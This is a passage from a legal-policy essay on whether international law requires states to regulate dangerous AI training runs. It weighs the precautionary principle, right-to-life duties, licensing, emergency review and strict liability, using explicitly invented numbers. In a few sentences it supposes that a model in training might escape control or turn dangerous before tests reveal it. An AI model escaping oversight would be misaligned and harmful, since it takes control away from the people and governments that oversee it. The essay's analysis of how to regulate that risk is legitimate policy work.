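2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration states this for the environment, and later treaties extend similar ideas to health and biotechnology.
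3. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including distant and uncertain ones. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered deaths from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes.
4. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and regulate it, even when private companies build the systems.

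They deliberately leave open what form the regulation should take. But the European Court's description of the duty mentions licensing, security and supervision of dangerous activities, which fits a licensing rule or an emergency procedure much better than a gap in the law.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that states must protect people from catastrophic AI harm, both as individuals and as a species, and relies partly on the absolute prohibition of genocide. That prohibition would seldom help in an emergency, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. A government that approved a reckless training run to save its own people would not have that intent.

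The second step is the most disputed. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) thought the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified crops found that no international court had yet recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, who thinks the principle creates a duty to act, argued in 2007 that it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues answer that it has always been about protecting human life too. They also rely on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 described a trend towards making precaution part of customary law and in 2024 held that states must apply it to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Both opinions concerned the sea, so it is not settled law that the principle extends to AI.

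Even a binding precautionary principle might only allow states to act, without requiring them to. The Australian jurist James Crawford described a version that justifies regulation a state chooses to adopt. WTO judges have let governments rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. That approach would help a country defend strict AI rules against a trade complaint, but it would not help a citizen force the country to adopt them.

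Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their products are safe. They cite Judge Weeramantry, who argued in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests that the party creating a danger usually holds the information about it. This resembles Ayres and Gertner's reason for penalty defaults. But the International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. A legislature that wants to reverse it for AI will have to write that into its statute.

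The third step is stronger, but it also has limits. The European Court has required a "real and immediate" risk when someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, and a plaintiff worried about a future AI system would struggle to meet that test. Human rights treaties bind states and place no direct duty on AI companies.

Where the danger is well understood, the older duty to prevent serious harm to other countries is a firmer basis. The International Court of Justice confirmed this duty for the environment in its 2025 climate opinion, and in 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible when activities in their territory cause serious environmental damage to people elsewhere. By extension, a government that knew a company's model could disable foreign hospitals would struggle to justify having no rules on its release. The danger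 that a training run might escape control is less certain, so an argument about it depends more on precaution.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid action, inaction and everything in between. They would do this in an AI emergency where both the training run and the rival might kill many people. Sunstein does accept precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. This is a good reason to regulate ordinary development, but it doesn't settle which catastrophe to guard against in the extreme case, where there is one on each side.

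Precaution faces a further difficulty, raised in the debate about AI consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that precaution requires a threshold of probability at which protective measures begin. Nobody can apply the principle with confidence if they are unsure whether an AI system is above or below that threshold. The paper also notes that precaution calls only for measures with relatively small downsides. Refusing a training run has a small downside if the rival is bluffing but a ruinous one if it is not.

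### A calculation with invented numbers

In a simple model, the choice depends on the chance *q* that a claimed emergency is real, the loss *B* that going ahead would avert if it is, and the harm *H* that going ahead would do if it is not. The numbers below are invented.

A ban scores zero and is the baseline for the other rules. If the law leaves the case open and the actor always goes ahead, the expected result is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*. If a reviewer approves a fraction *a* of real claims and a fraction *f* of false ones, the expected result is *qaB* − (1 − *q*)*fH*.

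Suppose the emergency is doubtful and the remedy dangerous, with *q* at 0.3, *B* at 100 and *H* at 400. The open gap yields 30 − 280, or −250. A reviewer who approves 80 per cent of real claims and 10 per cent of false ones yields 24 − 28, or −4, which is far better than the gap but slightly worse than the ban, which yields 0. To do better than the ban, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than about 8.6 per cent of false claims.

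Now suppose that the emergency is probably real and the remedy is less dangerous, so that *q* is 0.9, *B* is 400 and *H* is 100. The open gap yields 360 − 10, or 350. The reviewer yields only 288 − 1, or 287, because wrongly refusing a fifth of the real claims loses 72 in expected benefit, while stopping most of the false ones prevents only 9 in expected harm.

Working out the effect of strict liability takes two more invented numbers. Suppose the government pays the company 20 to go ahead. A company that could pay for all the harm would expect to pay 280 in the doubtful case and 10 in the likely one, so it would refuse in the first and accept in the second. A company with only 25 to lose would expect to pay at most 17.5 even in the doubtful case, so it would accept in both.

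| Rule | Doubtful emergency | Likely emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Open gap or permission, actor always goes ahead | −250 | 350 |
| Ban without exceptions | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer | −4 | 287 |
| Strict liability, company can pay in full | 0 | 350 |
| Strict liability, company has only 25 to lose | −250 | 350 |

The Martens-style principle has no row because its result depends entirely on how the actor reads it.

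Liability looks ideal when a company knows the odds of harm and can pay for all the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay for a real catastrophe. Leaving the law open would work equally well if the decision-maker were unbiased and well informed, because such a person would stop when the case was doubtful. The argument for leaving it open therefore depends on whether whoever is in charge is likely to meet those conditions.

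Going ahead beats a ban when *q* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*), which is 80 per cent in the doubtful case and 20 per cent in the likely one. Legislators do not know in advance which kind of emergency will come, and a reviewer is most useful when they are unsure. If they expect both kinds equally often, the average is 50 for the gap, 0 for the ban and 141.5 for the reviewer. With these numbers, the reviewer does better than the gap and the ban when likely emergencies are between roughly 1 and 80 per cent of the total.

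The model leaves out a great deal, including the time a review takes. If delay halved the loss averted, the reviewer's score in the likely case would fall from 287 to 143. The model also treats *q* as fixed, although people will make more false claims if claiming is easy. If *q* in the likely case dropped below about 0.53, the reviewer would score higher than the gap.

It also assumes that going ahead does harm only when the emergency is false, but a model might stop a rival's real attack and then escape control. Part of *H* could fall on other countries, whose people had no say. Averages make sense for losses a country can recover from, but a country destroyed by a catastrophe has no later chance to make up the loss. A legislature worried about that might refuse some gambles with a positive expected value.

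Nobody knows how accurately a reviewer would judge AI emergencies. The figures of 80 and 10 per cent depend on the reviewer usually being able to tell a real emergency from a false one, which might not be possible when the intelligence is secret or ambiguous.

### The example under each rule

In the earlier example, a country's statute bans training above a capability threshold without a regulator's approval, and its government believes that a rival will be able to disable its power grid within weeks.

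In the first version, the government asks a company to start an unapproved training run. A permissive closing rule would not allow this, because such a rule covers only acts that no other rule prohibits, and the statute prohibits this one. A Martens-style principle could influence how a judge reads an unclear ban, but it was not designed to override a clear one.

Under an ordinary licensing rule, the company could apply for permission but would probably not get it in time. It might need weeks to prepare a safety case, and a regulator allowed to approve only safe runs might still have to refuse. If the chips themselves required a licence, the company could not start the run even if its managers were willing to break the law.

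The emergency procedure suits this version best, because the company can still stop a training run. The reviewer could allow two weeks of training on isolated computers, require tests along the way, and decide again before anyone used the finished model. If better intelligence then showed that the rival was years away, the reviewer could order the company to delete the weights. The main risk is that the model becomes dangerous during those two weeks, before the tests reveal it.

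If strict liability replaced the ban, the company could start at once. It would probably ask the government to promise to cover any damages. With that promise, it would have little financial reason to be careful, and taxpayers would pay for its mistakes.

In the second version, the government asks the company to publish the weights of a model that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, so that hospitals and power companies can defend themselves. The statute has no rule about publication. Under a permissive rule, the company could publish immediately, and the rival could download the model the same day. Under a licensing rule that covered publication, the company would have to wait for a licence, and hospitals might stay vulnerable in the meantime.

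A general principle should apply here, since no specific rule does. It would require the company to consider everyone whose life was at stake, including patients in its own country and people the rival might attack with the model. It would not specify how to weigh them against each other, but it might still rule out publishing without first looking for a safer way to help the hospitals.

The emergency procedure is weaker in this version, because a two-week limit can't be enforced once other people have copies of the model. The reviewer would need stronger evidence to approve publication than to approve a training run. It should first ask whether the company could give hospitals and power companies supervised access on its own servers. If that would protect most of them, the reviewer could allow access for two weeks and refuse publication.

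Strict liability might prevent a publication that would do more good than harm, because anyone the rival harmed with the model could sue the company, while hospitals that avoided an attack would pay it nothing. Victims would also have to prove that the attackers had used this model, which could be very difficult once thousands of people had modified copies of it.
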